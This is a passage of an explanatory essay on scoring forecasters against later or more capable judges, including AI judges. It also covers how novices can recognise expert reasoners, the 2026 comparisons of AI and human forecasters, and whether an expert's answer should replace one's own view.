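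*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) also treats the common prior as a weakness. It points out that the last trader is extremely powerful, and considers a market with two groups of traders who have different priors. A reference agent from one group might ignore the other group's reports. Srinivasan and colleagues recommend averaging several reference agents, mainly to make payments less variable. Averaging would reduce one person's power, but a group that supplied most of the reference agents would still set the standard.

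In another equilibrium, everyone expects everyone else to repeat the same number, so nobody can do better than repeat it. Paying forecasters for improving on the previous report makes this unattractive, because everyone scored after the first person earns nothing. A worse equilibrium is possible if the organisers try to pay out sooner by scoring each person against a reference agent a fixed, even number of places later. Forecasters can then alternate between reports of 0 and 1, so that each completely corrects the previous report, agrees perfectly with her reference agent and earns an infinite payment. Using a single final reference agent prevents this and limits the organisers' losses.

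Srinivasan and colleagues say that related schemes have had limited testing, with mixed results, and that the most important next step is to test the scheme they propose. Their theory also covers only judges with more information. An AI that reasons better from the same evidence doesn't fit the model, although the basic result about expected payments still applies to it.

### Reciprocal scoring

A simpler method doesn't require a better-informed judge. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide people with good forecasting records into two separate teams and pay each person for being close to the other team's median forecast. The blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* gives the intuition that if all the forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

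Forecasters rewarded for matching each other could also settle on an answer that took little thought. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They might all answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Once all three give the same answer, none of them can gain by changing theirs alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna will always do the serious work, and expect that doing it themselves would lead them to the same answer, only 500 million is stable.

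Karger and colleagues discuss four ways the method could fail:

- A forecaster might expect the other team to be biased and copy the bias. Choosing people with strong records makes this less likely.
- She might ignore something that she thinks the other team doesn't know. Large teams help here. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%.
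- People might be lazy. The organisers can make them explain their forecasts and can reward good explanations.
- Friends on opposite teams might agree on their answers. Anonymous teams, or more than two of them, make this harder.

The second remedy relies on the 50 searches being independent and on enough of the team using the fact to move its median. The accompanying mathematical model also leaves out a problem that the geologist faced. It assumes that forecasters begin with no opinion about the quantity, so each one's best guess at the others' forecasts is her own estimate. If they began with a shared opinion, each would expect the others' forecasts to be closer to that opinion than her own estimate was, and would move her report toward it.

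In June 2021 the researchers tested the method on questions about topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices, whose answers would soon be known. They randomly divided 1,284 people recruited online into three groups. Two groups competed for $100 prizes, one for being close to the actual outcomes and the other for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The third group could win the same prizes by lottery. The table gives median errors relative to the lottery group's average, and lower numbers are better.

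| Group | People | Error of best estimates | Error of whole ranges | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes by lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

For best estimates, scoring people against superforecasters worked about as well as scoring them against outcomes. For ranges, it worked slightly less well. This is the nearest thing to a direct test of paying ordinary people to predict a more capable group. But the questions were favourable, because someone guessing what a superforecaster will say about next month's oil price has little reason to say anything other than what she thinks the price will be. The experiment doesn't show what people would do if they expected the superforecasters to be wrong.

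In a second study in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters estimated how many American deaths from COVID-19 various policies would prevent. Nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy the government didn't adopt. The teams had no contact, but they ranked 13 policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They may have agreed because they were right or because they read the same epidemiological models.

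Their forecasts of deaths without any new policy could be checked, and were too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but just under 379,000 people died. Both teams together ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy, but several later studies found only weak evidence for it. Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always given their true beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated that their forecasts and beliefs differed by about 15% on average.

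In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range questions about human survival, like those in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. No one in the tournament could wait for the outcome, so the survey answers from the second study matter more than the accuracy scores from the first.

### Proxy scoring

Scoring a forecast against an estimate of the event's probability can be useful even when the outcome is known. Suppose an event had a 5% chance and happened. A forecaster who said 6% gets a poor quadratic score of 0.88 against the outcome, but 0.0004 against a good estimate of the chance, say 4%. *Proxy scoring rules*, which Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed in 2017, use such an estimate as a proxy for the outcome, usually building it from many people's forecasts. They keep the incentive for honesty if the proxy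 is unbiased, meaning that each forecaster expects it to equal her own credence on average.

When luck affects scores less, organisers can identify good forecasters sooner. *The forecasting proficiency test* estimates that it takes around 100 resolved questions to distinguish skill from luck, and its author recalls that the original project to find superforecasters took nine months.

In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a related method on two past tournaments, one with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions and the other with 304 forecasters and 58 questions. They scored each forecaster against the average forecast of that person's most accurate rivals, typically the best 5%. They then checked how well these scores, based on 5 to 40 questions, predicted the person's accuracy on ten other questions. In both tournaments, the new scores predicted this accuracy better than scores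 based on actual outcomes did.

Contestants might start predicting each other. *WOMAC* replies that the method chooses the rivals by their accuracy against real events, which ties the standard to something outside the group. That seems a strong reply when most questions resolve. But, as the paper acknowledges, old data can't show how people would behave if they knew about the rule. In principle, the method could choose rivals by their accuracy on resolved questions and use their average to score an unresolved one. The rivals would then need to be good at both kinds of question.

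### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) is a scoring method for questions on which nobody's answer can serve as the standard. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted. If 40% of people answer "yes" when the average prediction was 30%, then "yes" earns log(0.40/0.30) = 0.29 and "no" earns log(0.60/0.70) = −0.15. People also earn money for accurate predictions.

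Rewarding answers that prove more common than the group predicted can encourage honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone whose honest answer is "yes" expects "yes" to be more common than the rest of the group expects, so she should expect it to beat the group's prediction. This reasoning holds only if there are many respondents and they share a common prior. Karger and colleagues cite a study in which the method made people more honest in online surveys. They also describe a variant, *choice-matching*, which scores each person partly on the predictions of others who chose the same answer.

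Truth serum reveals what people think now. It could check whether a crowd's published forecasts are sincere, but anyone using them to predict what a better reasoner would conclude still has to assume that the crowd's sincere opinion is a good guide.

### AI judges

Two proposals settle markets by the information that traders provide. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) modifies a prediction market for scientific questions so that gains and losses depend on the information obtained, regardless of the truth. In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) let traders submit evidence as well as bets, and use an AI to check the evidence.

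The main example is deciding which AI model is better at some task. Each piece of evidence is a test question with its correct answer, and it supports every model that answers correctly. When enough evidence has arrived, the market picks a winner at random, giving models with more support a higher chance. With one possible setting, a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right has an 88% chance of winning against one that gets 40. If a question both models answered correctly is replaced by one that only the stronger model gets right, the stronger model's chance rises to 89%. Because a single piece of evidence makes so little difference, traders gain little by withholding evidence that hurts their bets.

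An AI judge checks each piece of evidence, and anyone who disagrees can put up money to dispute its decision. Hossain and colleagues considered having traders check each other's evidence, but found that the usual guarantees for such schemes don't apply when the checkers also hold bets. Unlike a self-resolving market, which settles bets using the last person's opinion, this market leaves a record that outsiders can inspect.

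The design doesn't remove the gap between the judge and the truth. Hossain and colleagues distinguish a trader's belief about the event from her belief about how the market will resolve, and the market pays her to report the second. If traders happen to submit mostly arithmetic questions, the price predicts which model will win on arithmetic.

Gooen has since suggested something similar on a smaller scale. *My current claims and cruxes on LLM forecasting* describes standardised, portable procedures built on language models that could resolve subjective questions. Forecasters could learn how such a procedure behaves by running it on practice questions, which would give them feedback much faster than waiting for AGI. These practice runs would also make the procedure's weaknesses easy to find.

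None of these studies paid people to predict an AI's conclusion on a question that nothing else could settle.

### Waiting for advanced AI

Gooen originally proposed a tournament or market in which most questions would stay open until shortly after AGI arrived. The rules might require this to happen within 30 years, and judging would start once AI passed some agreed threshold. He didn't mind whether the AGI judged the questions itself or a group of people judged them with its help.

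He expected the scheme to lower costs as well as improve judgements, because organisers could put off much of the work of writing precise questions and working out their answers, which is one of the main costs of forecasting. The scheme depends on contracts surviving the transition, and he thought there was a more than 20% chance that they would last for a significant time afterwards. He also pointed out that the quality of the eventual judging matters less than what forecasters expect of it, because those expectations motivate them now.

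He acknowledged that many people would find the idea strange, and that the authorities of a world with AGI might have such different values and beliefs that their answers would seem arcane and useless to us. He concluded that the idea was worth trying on a small scale, and suggested asking forecasters whether it would be obvious by 2025 that the idea was terrible.

Commenters objected, among other things, that forecasters would get no feedback for years. People improve by finding out where they were wrong, and organisers need results to know whose forecasts deserve more weight. This seems to me the most damaging objection to a scheme with only long-range questions, but organisers could add short-range questions and judge forecasters by those, as *WOMAC* does.

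Another commenter argued that people have less reason to work on a question that may never resolve. If a question has an 80% chance of never being settled, a $100 prize is worth $20 to someone deciding how hard to work for it. A delay of years also prevents the cycle in which good forecasters earn money, gain influence and put more into their next forecasts. He called the idea "pretty dead-on-arrival" as a way to attract serious traders, and gave it less than a 4% chance of adding $1 million more in value than paying some smart people for their best opinions.

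Gooen agreed that it would work poorly as a traditional prediction market, but thought tournaments or heavily subsidised markets might do better, with the money invested in ordinary assets meanwhile. He argued that the comparison with a tax fails when a question goes unresolved because everyone is dead. Suppose there is a 50% chance that everyone will die in a week, and someone can pay $50 now to receive $70 in two weeks if people survive. She loses $15 on average. But if everyone dies, she would mostly not have had time to spend the $50 anyway, so the deal may still be good.

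This answers the objection better for a forecaster's savings than for her work. If she spends a month on a question, she has lost the month whether or not she survives to be paid, and Gooen conceded that time might be the real loss. His reply also doesn't cover cases where everyone survives but contracts lapse, or where AGI arrives after the deadline, so the tax applies in full there. He gave the scheme about a 2% chance of being considered useful in ten years, in which case it might be worth anything from $10,000 to $20 million.

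A third objection was that money might be worthless after AGI, either because no one would be left to spend it or because everyone would already live in luxury. A forecaster's bets would then be worth more or less to her depending on how well she expects AGI to go, which makes bets about AGI itself especially hard to interpret. Gooen thought money would probably still be valuable, since a person who owned a millionth of all resources might own a millionth of whatever AGI produced. He added that only some people would need to believe this, because they could buy the claims of those who don't. He was more worried that forecasters would have to believe AGI was coming within the time limit.

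### Chained markets

Someone in the discussion suggested a chain of yearly markets, so that traders would get paid every year instead of waiting until the end. Each market would resolve to the price in the following year's market, except the last, which would resolve to the real answer.

The critic replied that the markets' prices could match each other while having no connection to reality. Suppose the right price for a claim is 40 cents, but it trades at 10 cents and everyone expects it to trade at 10 cents next year. Someone who knows the right price can buy at 10 cents, but she will only get 10 cents back next year. To profit, she has to keep buying into each new market until the end, which is the wait that the chain was supposed to avoid. The defence was that prices might correct gradually. If the price rises to 20 cents next year and 30 cents the year after, someone who bought at 10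 cents doubles her money in the first year.

Traders' willingness to start correcting a price depends partly on how soon they think the judge might arrive. If there is a 10% chance each year that the real answer replaces next year's price, a share at 10 cents is worth 0.10 × 40 + 0.90 × 10 = 13 cents to the informed trader, and a 30% return should attract buyers. If the chance is 1%, the share is worth 10.3 cents, a 3% return that a savings account might beat. So a chain can keep prices accurate when people think AGI could come at any time, but it helps little when they are confident it is decades away.

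### Predicting the judge's quirks

Even when a later judge is certain to rule, forecasters earn money by predicting its mistakes as well as its insights. Suppose a forecaster thinks a claim has a 60% chance of being true, but knows that the judge overrates claims of this kind and expects its verdict to average 0.70. Any rule that pays her to report the average verdict she expects will pay her to report 0.70. The judge's error then appears in the forecasts years before the verdict, and readers may mistake it for the crowd's own opinion of the claim.

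The organisers can reduce the problem by asking for each forecaster's own opinion separately, though they couldn't reward its accuracy. They can also average the verdicts of several judges with different habits. Any quirks the judges share will remain, and AI judges trained in similar ways may share many.

*Random auditing* helps more. After the forecasts are in, the organisers choose a few questions at random and investigate them much more carefully. Like Van Nostrand's forecasters, people who don't know which questions will be chosen have reason to be careful with all of them. Gooen has described a similar system in which one reliable forecaster makes many predictions and a second person checks a small sample.

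Audited questions have to count much more than the others. Suppose the organisers audit 10% of questions and score the rest against the ordinary judge. If all questions count equally, the forecaster who believes 0.60 and expects the judge to average 0.70 should report 0.69. If an audited question counts nine times as much as an ordinary one, she should report 0.65. To bring her report down to 0.61, it would have to count 81 times as much.

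The organisers could instead ignore the ordinary judge and pay only for audited questions, at ten times the usual rate. If the audits find the truth, the forecaster should report exactly 0.60. Her income will depend much more on luck, and people who dislike risk may demand more money or decline to take part.

No audit today can find the truth on the questions Gooen wanted to leave until after AGI. A panel of experts could spend a month on each audited question, but forecasters would then have reason to predict the panel's quirks. Auditing therefore works best when events will settle some of the questions and forecasters can't tell which.

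## How can one tell that another reasoner is more capable?

Someone has to choose the judge before any of these schemes can work, and that person may understand the subject less well than any of the candidates. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, examines the human version of this problem. A novice hears two people who both claim to be experts, in the everyday sense, and who contradict each other. She has no opinions on the subject that she trusts enough to test them with. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

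- the arguments each gives for their own view and against the other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what third parties think of their expertise, including any credentials they have awarded
- their interests and biases
- their track records

### What a novice can use

Arguments help least when the novice can't follow them. Many of the premises are *esoteric*, Goldman's term for premises she can't check herself, and she can't judge how well they support the conclusion either. She may still notice that one person answers every objection while the other doesn't. Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater knowledge, but warns that a skilled debater can give the same impression. Fluency is an even weaker sign in a language model, which can quickly produce a polished case for either side of most disputes.

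Agreement among experts adds evidence only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose an expert answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. A novice who starts at 50% should move to 80% when she hears his verdict, and to 94% if a second, independent expert of the same quality agrees. If the second expert simply repeats the first, she should stay at 80%, and a hundred more followers would make no difference. Goldman shows that agreement can add no evidence even when the second person doesn't always copy the first. If he has a 40% chance of endorsing the first expert's view whether or not it is true, his agreement isn't evidence that it is true. Agreement between two AI systems built on the same underlying model may add little evidence because they may not be independent enough.

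Credentials raise the same problem, because the novice has to know whose credentials to trust. It is easier to find out what an expert stands to gain. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions. But often the experts on both sides have something to gain.

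Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because a claim that only specialists can assess today may later become one that anybody can check. His example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Most people in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such things right must know something the novice doesn't. The evidence is stronger when there were many possible answers, because luck is then a less likely explanation. A lucky guess is very unlikely to land a spacecraft on the moon, for example. A novice can also check some answers without being able to find them. Someone who can't factor 8,051 can still multiply 83 by 97 to check somebody else's answer.

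In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) replies that these tests fail in the disputes where people most need them. New brake pads that work well show that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the car needed them. Economists and epidemiologists still disagree about whether lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic did more good than harm, so a novice can't look up who was right. According to Levy, records that are easy to read tend to end a dispute, and the disputes that last are mostly those in which the record itself is contested. He concludes that the tests help people extend trust they already have, but can't establish whether that trust was well placed.

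This is a serious problem for anyone choosing between rival economists, but less so for anyone comparing forecasters who answer the same precisely worded questions, because everyone can agree on the results. Interpreting the forecasters' records still takes some care.

### Calibration is not enough

Calibration alone can't identify an expert. The weather forecaster who said "0.3" every morning was one example, and *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) makes the point more strongly. Someone who knows nothing about the weather can follow a procedure that guarantees calibrated forecasts in the long run, whatever the weather does.

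The average quadratic score does better, because it is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. Lower scores are better. To calculate the two parts, we group the days by forecast. The calibration part is the average squared difference between each forecast and the fraction of days in its group when it rained. The refinement part is the average variance of the weather within the groups, which is small if the forecaster has separated wet days from dry ones. Foster and Hart illustrate this with a place where it rains every other day.

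| Forecasts | Calibration part | Refinement part | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% on wet days, 25% on dry days | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 100% on wet days, 0% on dry days | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The forecaster in the second row is badly calibrated but much more useful than the one in the first, because anyone who keeps a record of her forecasts can learn to read "75%" as "certain". Foster and Hart prove that this kind of correction works even while the record is still growing, if each forecast is replaced with the frequency of rain on earlier days when she gave the same forecast. Relabelling cannot help the forecaster who always says 50%, because she never distinguishes one day from another.

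DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, order calibrated forecasters by refinement. Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if adding random noise to A's forecasts could produce forecasts with the same statistical properties as B's. A person who can consult only one of them should then prefer A, whatever decision she has to make. The ordering runs from a forecaster who always states the base rate, at the bottom, to one who is always certain and always right, at the top.

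Many pairs of forecasters can't be ranked for every purpose. Suppose it rains on half of all days and two forecasters are both calibrated. The first says 0% on a tenth of days, 100% on another tenth and 50% on the rest. The second says 30% on half of the days and 70% on the other half. Someone who has to guess every day whether it will rain would be right 70% of the time using the second forecaster, but only 60% using the first. But someone who needs to be at least 80% sure of rain before cancelling an event can only use the first. The quadratic score, where lower is better, also slightly favours the first, by 0.20 to 0.21. So even when two forecasters' records are complete, there may be no single answer to which is more capable.

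DeGroot (1987) concludes in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* that, among calibrated experts, the best are those whose forecasts are hardest to predict. An expert whose answer is nearly certain in advance can hardly change anyone's mind. The specialist with the medical test was worth consulting because the family doctor couldn't predict whether he would answer 0.66 or 0.05.

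### How many questions does it take?

Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, gives the formula we need. If an event has a true chance *p* and a forecaster says *q*, her expected quadratic score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term is luck that no forecaster can remove, and the second is her own error.

Suppose one good forecaster is typically off by 5 percentage points and another by 10, in random directions. The expected gap between their scores is 0.10² − 0.05² = 0.0075 per question. But the gap on any one question also depends on luck, because whether the event happens changes it by twice the distance between the two forecasts. That distance is typically about 0.112. If the true chances are spread evenly between 5% and 95%, as in Aldous's simulations, the standard deviation of an outcome is about 0.41. The standard deviation of the gap is therefore about 2 × 0.112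 × 0.41 = 0.092, twelve times the expected gap.

Averaging over *n* questions divides this noise by √*n*. For the expected gap to be twice the remaining noise, which is roughly the usual standard for statistical significance, we need

*n* = (2 × 0.092 / 0.0075)² ≈ 600

Even then, the better forecaster has only about an even chance of passing the test. She would need about 1,200 questions for an 80% chance. With 100 questions, she would get the better score 77% of the time in Aldous's simulations. The earlier estimate that 100 questions can separate skill from luck may be reasonable for testing whether someone has any skill, but it is far too low for ranking two highly skilled forecasters.

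The problem gets worse as forecasters become more accurate. Distinguishing a perfect forecaster from one who is off by 5 points, to the same standard, would take about 1,100 questions. A superhuman forecaster might therefore be hard to recognise from its scores alone.

Picking the winner of a large contest is also an unreliable way to find the most capable forecaster. Aldous simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged from 0 to 30 points. The winner was most often around the hundredth most accurate, and the very best contestants never won. The best all made nearly the same forecasts and got nearly the same score, while some of the many less accurate contestants erred in the right direction by chance. Aldous assumed that contestants' errors were independent, which exaggerates the effect, because real forecasters often make the same mistakes.

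Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues had AI agents write and resolve their 1,499 questions, partly because large samples are needed. Of the models they tested on these questions, Gemini 3 Pro had a quadratic score of 0.134 and GPT-5 was slightly worse at 0.149, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash managed only 0.179. Since 29% of the events happened, a forecaster who said 29% every time would have scored about 0.21. When a human expert rechecked 100 of the automated answers, four were wrong, and such errors add some noise to the scores.

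### Looking for contradictions

When there are no outcomes to score against, one can still check whether a system's answers are consistent with each other, as Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They found that a chess engine gave conflicting evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4's forecasts for sports records moved back and forth over the years, although a record can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a serious crime to his history.

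The rules of probability supply many such checks for a forecaster:

| Check | What the answers must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Rewording | Two questions with the same meaning get the same answer |
| Negation | P(*A*) + P(not *A*) = 1 |
| Deadlines | P(by 2030) is no higher than P(by 2035) |
| Conjunction | P(*A* and *B*) is no higher than P(*A*) |
| Conditional forecasts | P(*A* and *B*) = P(*B*) × P(*A* given *B*) |

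*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and colleagues, 2024) measures how bad a contradiction is by how much money a trader could make from it. If a system gives 60% to a claim and 60% to its negation, a trader can sell it a ticket on each for $60, pay out $100 on the one that turns out true, and keep a sure $20. In the researchers' tests, models with fewer contradictions also tended to get better scores once their questions had resolved, so the checks give an early, indirect sign of accuracy.

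Later work has extended the idea to changes over time. The test for predictable revisions that He, Shirado and colleagues applied to language models' reasoning also doesn't require knowing the outcomes.

A contradiction proves that something is wrong but doesn't show which answer is wrong. In the example, replacing both 60% forecasts with 50% would improve their combined quadratic score from 0.52 to 0.50, whether the claim is true or false. But a contradiction doesn't prove that the system is less capable than its user. People contradict themselves too, and chess engines that fail these checks still beat every human player.

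Passing a consistency check is weaker evidence about a system's judgement than failing one. A system that answers 50% to everything passes every check in the table except the last, and a system that is certain of one detailed but false story about the future can pass them all. Developers can also remove contradictions without improving the underlying judgement, for example by having the system forecast a claim and then calculating the forecast for its negation from that answer. Consistency checks are therefore better for ruling out a judge, or for finding questions on which it is unreliable, than for showing that a judge is reliable.

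### AI forecasters in 2026

We can try all of these methods at once on AI forecasters. Many of their users couldn't forecast as well, and people with good credentials disagree about how capable the systems are.

Until recently, superforecasters clearly outperformed language models. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested models on 464 Metaculus questions. The best models appeared to beat the site's crowd but did significantly worse than superforecasters. Some other papers claimed parity, but *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that they used questions that had already been resolved. That makes it hard to rule out that information about the outcome reached the model.

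Metaculus avoids this by having a team of professional forecasters and a team of bots answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the following scores, where 0 means the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
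| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The professionals are still ahead, but their summer lead is so small that it could easily be luck. Its p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about 6 points, so a modest lead for either side would fit the data. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Adding more bots to the team didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.1, much worse than the team of the best ten.

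The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with about fifty questions, has also been close. People took the first two places in the spring of 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 a bot was leading the summer contest and AI systems held five of the top ten places. Given Aldous's simulations, coming first in a large field on fifty questions is weak evidence of ability, and the number of bots near the top is better evidence.

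Another test is whether a reasoner can make money in markets. The founder of an AI forecasting company told Astral Codex Ten that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. A profit of that size is hard to explain by luck, but it may come as much from speed and diligence as from judgement, because an AI can look for mispriced bets in hundreds of markets a week, which no person could do.

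### The dispute over ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute made the most debated claim of parity in July 2026. According to Epoch AI, the institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, uses two kinds of question. "Market" questions come from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, while a program generates "dataset" questions from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. Scores run from 0 to 100, and an uninformed guess gets 50.

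Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. It objects that the institute's extrapolation from superforecasters' 2024 predictions compares answers to different questions, and so depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. It also points to a different version of the leaderboard, on which superforecasters still rank first and lead the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8.

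Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that access to data helps more than judgement on many questions, and that because the benchmark tests several systems every two weeks, one will eventually match the superforecasters by chance. If each of 20 slightly weaker systems had an independent 5% chance of matching them, at least one would do so 64% of the time.

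The superforecasters' sample is also small. *The copier line*, a post that examines the benchmark's code, reports that their overall score gives equal weight to 57 market questions and 521 dataset questions, so each market question counts about nine times as much as a dataset question. By the calculation above, on 57 questions a forecaster who is typically off by 10 points would beat one who is typically off by 5 points more than a quarter of the time. This weakens the evidence for the superforecasters' lead on market questions as well as for the claim of parity. The benchmark also measures a market question's difficulty by how wrong the market price was, so a system could do as well as the market by copying the price.

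A novice can't easily settle an argument about difficulty adjustments, which supports Levy. Goldman's advice to look at each side's interests helps a little. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to doubt AI forecasters, and de Neufville, who thinks they are now close to the best people, works with Preseen. But de Neufville wrote a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete, and he explains what changed his mind. The Metaculus results are stronger evidence than either side's arguments because they come from a direct contest. They suggest that the best AI systems and the best human forecasters are now about equally good at questions of this kind.

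### From short-range questions to uncheckable ones

Most of this evidence comes from questions that resolve within months. Whether it justifies trusting a reasoner on other questions depends on how similar those questions are. We trust astronomers about an eclipse in 2130 because they have used the same method to predict many earlier eclipses. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting how societies will change over a century.

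Skill can vary a lot even among short-range questions. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested 2025 models without web access on 25 questions in each of six subjects. GPT-5 was right on 84% of the questions on geopolitics but only 52% of those on sport. Adding news articles improved some forecasts and worsened others. When asked whether "MATS applications" would open in March, one model correctly interpreted MATS as an academic programme, but after reading the news it interpreted MATS as a trucking show. The exact percentages mean little with so few questions per subject, and current systems are much stronger, but a good average can still hide mistakes like this.

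In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, human forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no relationship with their beliefs about long-term risk. If equally accurate forecasters can disagree widely about the year 2100, we can't use their short-range records to decide which of them to believe.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and that researchers should next find out how this success declines as the questions become less traditional. Researchers could lengthen the forecasts in steps, from three months ahead to a year and then to five, and measure how quickly accuracy falls. They could also use questions that have answers but appear not to. For example, a system could judge a disputed point of history before an archive opened its sealed papers on the subject. A system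 that did well on many such questions would deserve more trust on questions that never resolve, though it could still fail on questions unlike any of these.

For now, people mostly have to compare one forecaster's answer with another's. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems whether the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. Their agreement is reassuring only to the extent that the three reached their answers independently, and the two AI systems probably read many of the same sources.

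The same systems put the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI at 1% and 2.2%. By the method used above, if 1% were exactly right, it would take about 1,100 questions like this one to show that 1% was the better forecast. Alexander, who writes the blog, supports efforts to bring about such a treaty, and he decided that AI forecasters were probably not reliable on this kind of question. He had some reason to think so, since AI experts have sometimes predicted progress in AI better than superforecasters have. But he admitted that it looked bad to have rejected the systems' advice the first time it seriously challenged his own views.

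## Should its answer replace one's own view or be weighed with it?

Alexander set aside the AI systems' forecasts of a treaty because he doubted that they were reliable on that kind of question. If he had thought them clearly better judges than he was, he could have dropped his own opinion and adopted theirs, a policy philosophers call *preemption*. Or he could have treated their forecasts as strong evidence and combined them with his own opinion and everything else he knew, which philosophers call the *total evidence view*.

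### The case for replacing one's own reasons

Joseph Raz developed the idea of preemption for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief in a 2012 book. According to *Epistemic Authority*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she holds that an authority's belief gives a person a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". The person still has her other reasons but shouldn't let them affect her answer. Zagzebski compares this to a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing how late she is.

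Raz's main argument for replacing one's own view with an authority's is about success rates. Lackey (2018) quotes and criticises it in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. Suppose someone makes more mistakes than the authority. She makes up her own mind first, then gives the authority's answer some extra weight when they disagree. When the extra weight is enough to change her answer, she will be wrong only as often as the authority. When it isn't, she will overrule the authority and keep her own higher rate of mistakes. She would therefore do better never to overrule it.

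Zagzebski also describes an experiment in which subjects guess whether a green or a red light will flash next. The green light flashes 75% of the time and the red light 25%. Rats always choose green, so they are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

### A test with numbers

Suppose an expert answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a novice answers 60% correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42% of the questions, and the expert will be right in 0.36 / 0.42, or about 86%, of those disagreements. The novice will be right 90% of the time if she always adopts the expert's answer, but only 75% of the time if she keeps her own in a randomly chosen half of the disagreements.

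So Raz is right about verdicts, whether or not the errors are independent. The expert's success rate is 30 percentage points higher than the novice's, so the share of questions that only the expert gets right must exceed the share that only the novice gets right by 30 points.

His argument works less well for credences. When the novice and the expert agree, the expert is right in 0.54 / 0.58, or about 93%, of cases. A novice who ignores her own opinion will always have a credence of 0.90 in the expert's answer, while one who considers it will have 0.93 when they agree and 0.86 when they disagree. Considering her own opinion improves her expected quadratic score only from 0.0900 to 0.0887, but it could matter if she needs to be 92% sure before she acts.

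Correlated errors can change this completely. In each row of the next table, the expert is still right 90% of the time and the novice 60%.

| How the errors are related | Novice's success when the expert is right | Novice's success when the expert is wrong | Expert's success when they agree | Expert's success when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60% | 60% | 93% | 86% |
| Moderately correlated | 62.5% | 37.5% | 90% | 90% |
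| The novice makes every mistake the expert makes | 67% | 0% | 86% | 100% |

With moderately correlated errors, the novice's opinion adds no information once she knows the expert's, so preemption gives exactly the right credence. In the last row, her agreement makes the expert less likely to be right. She gets wrong every trick question that he gets wrong, so if she disagrees with him, he must be right. To use her own opinion, a novice therefore has to know how her errors are related to the expert's, and few people know this.

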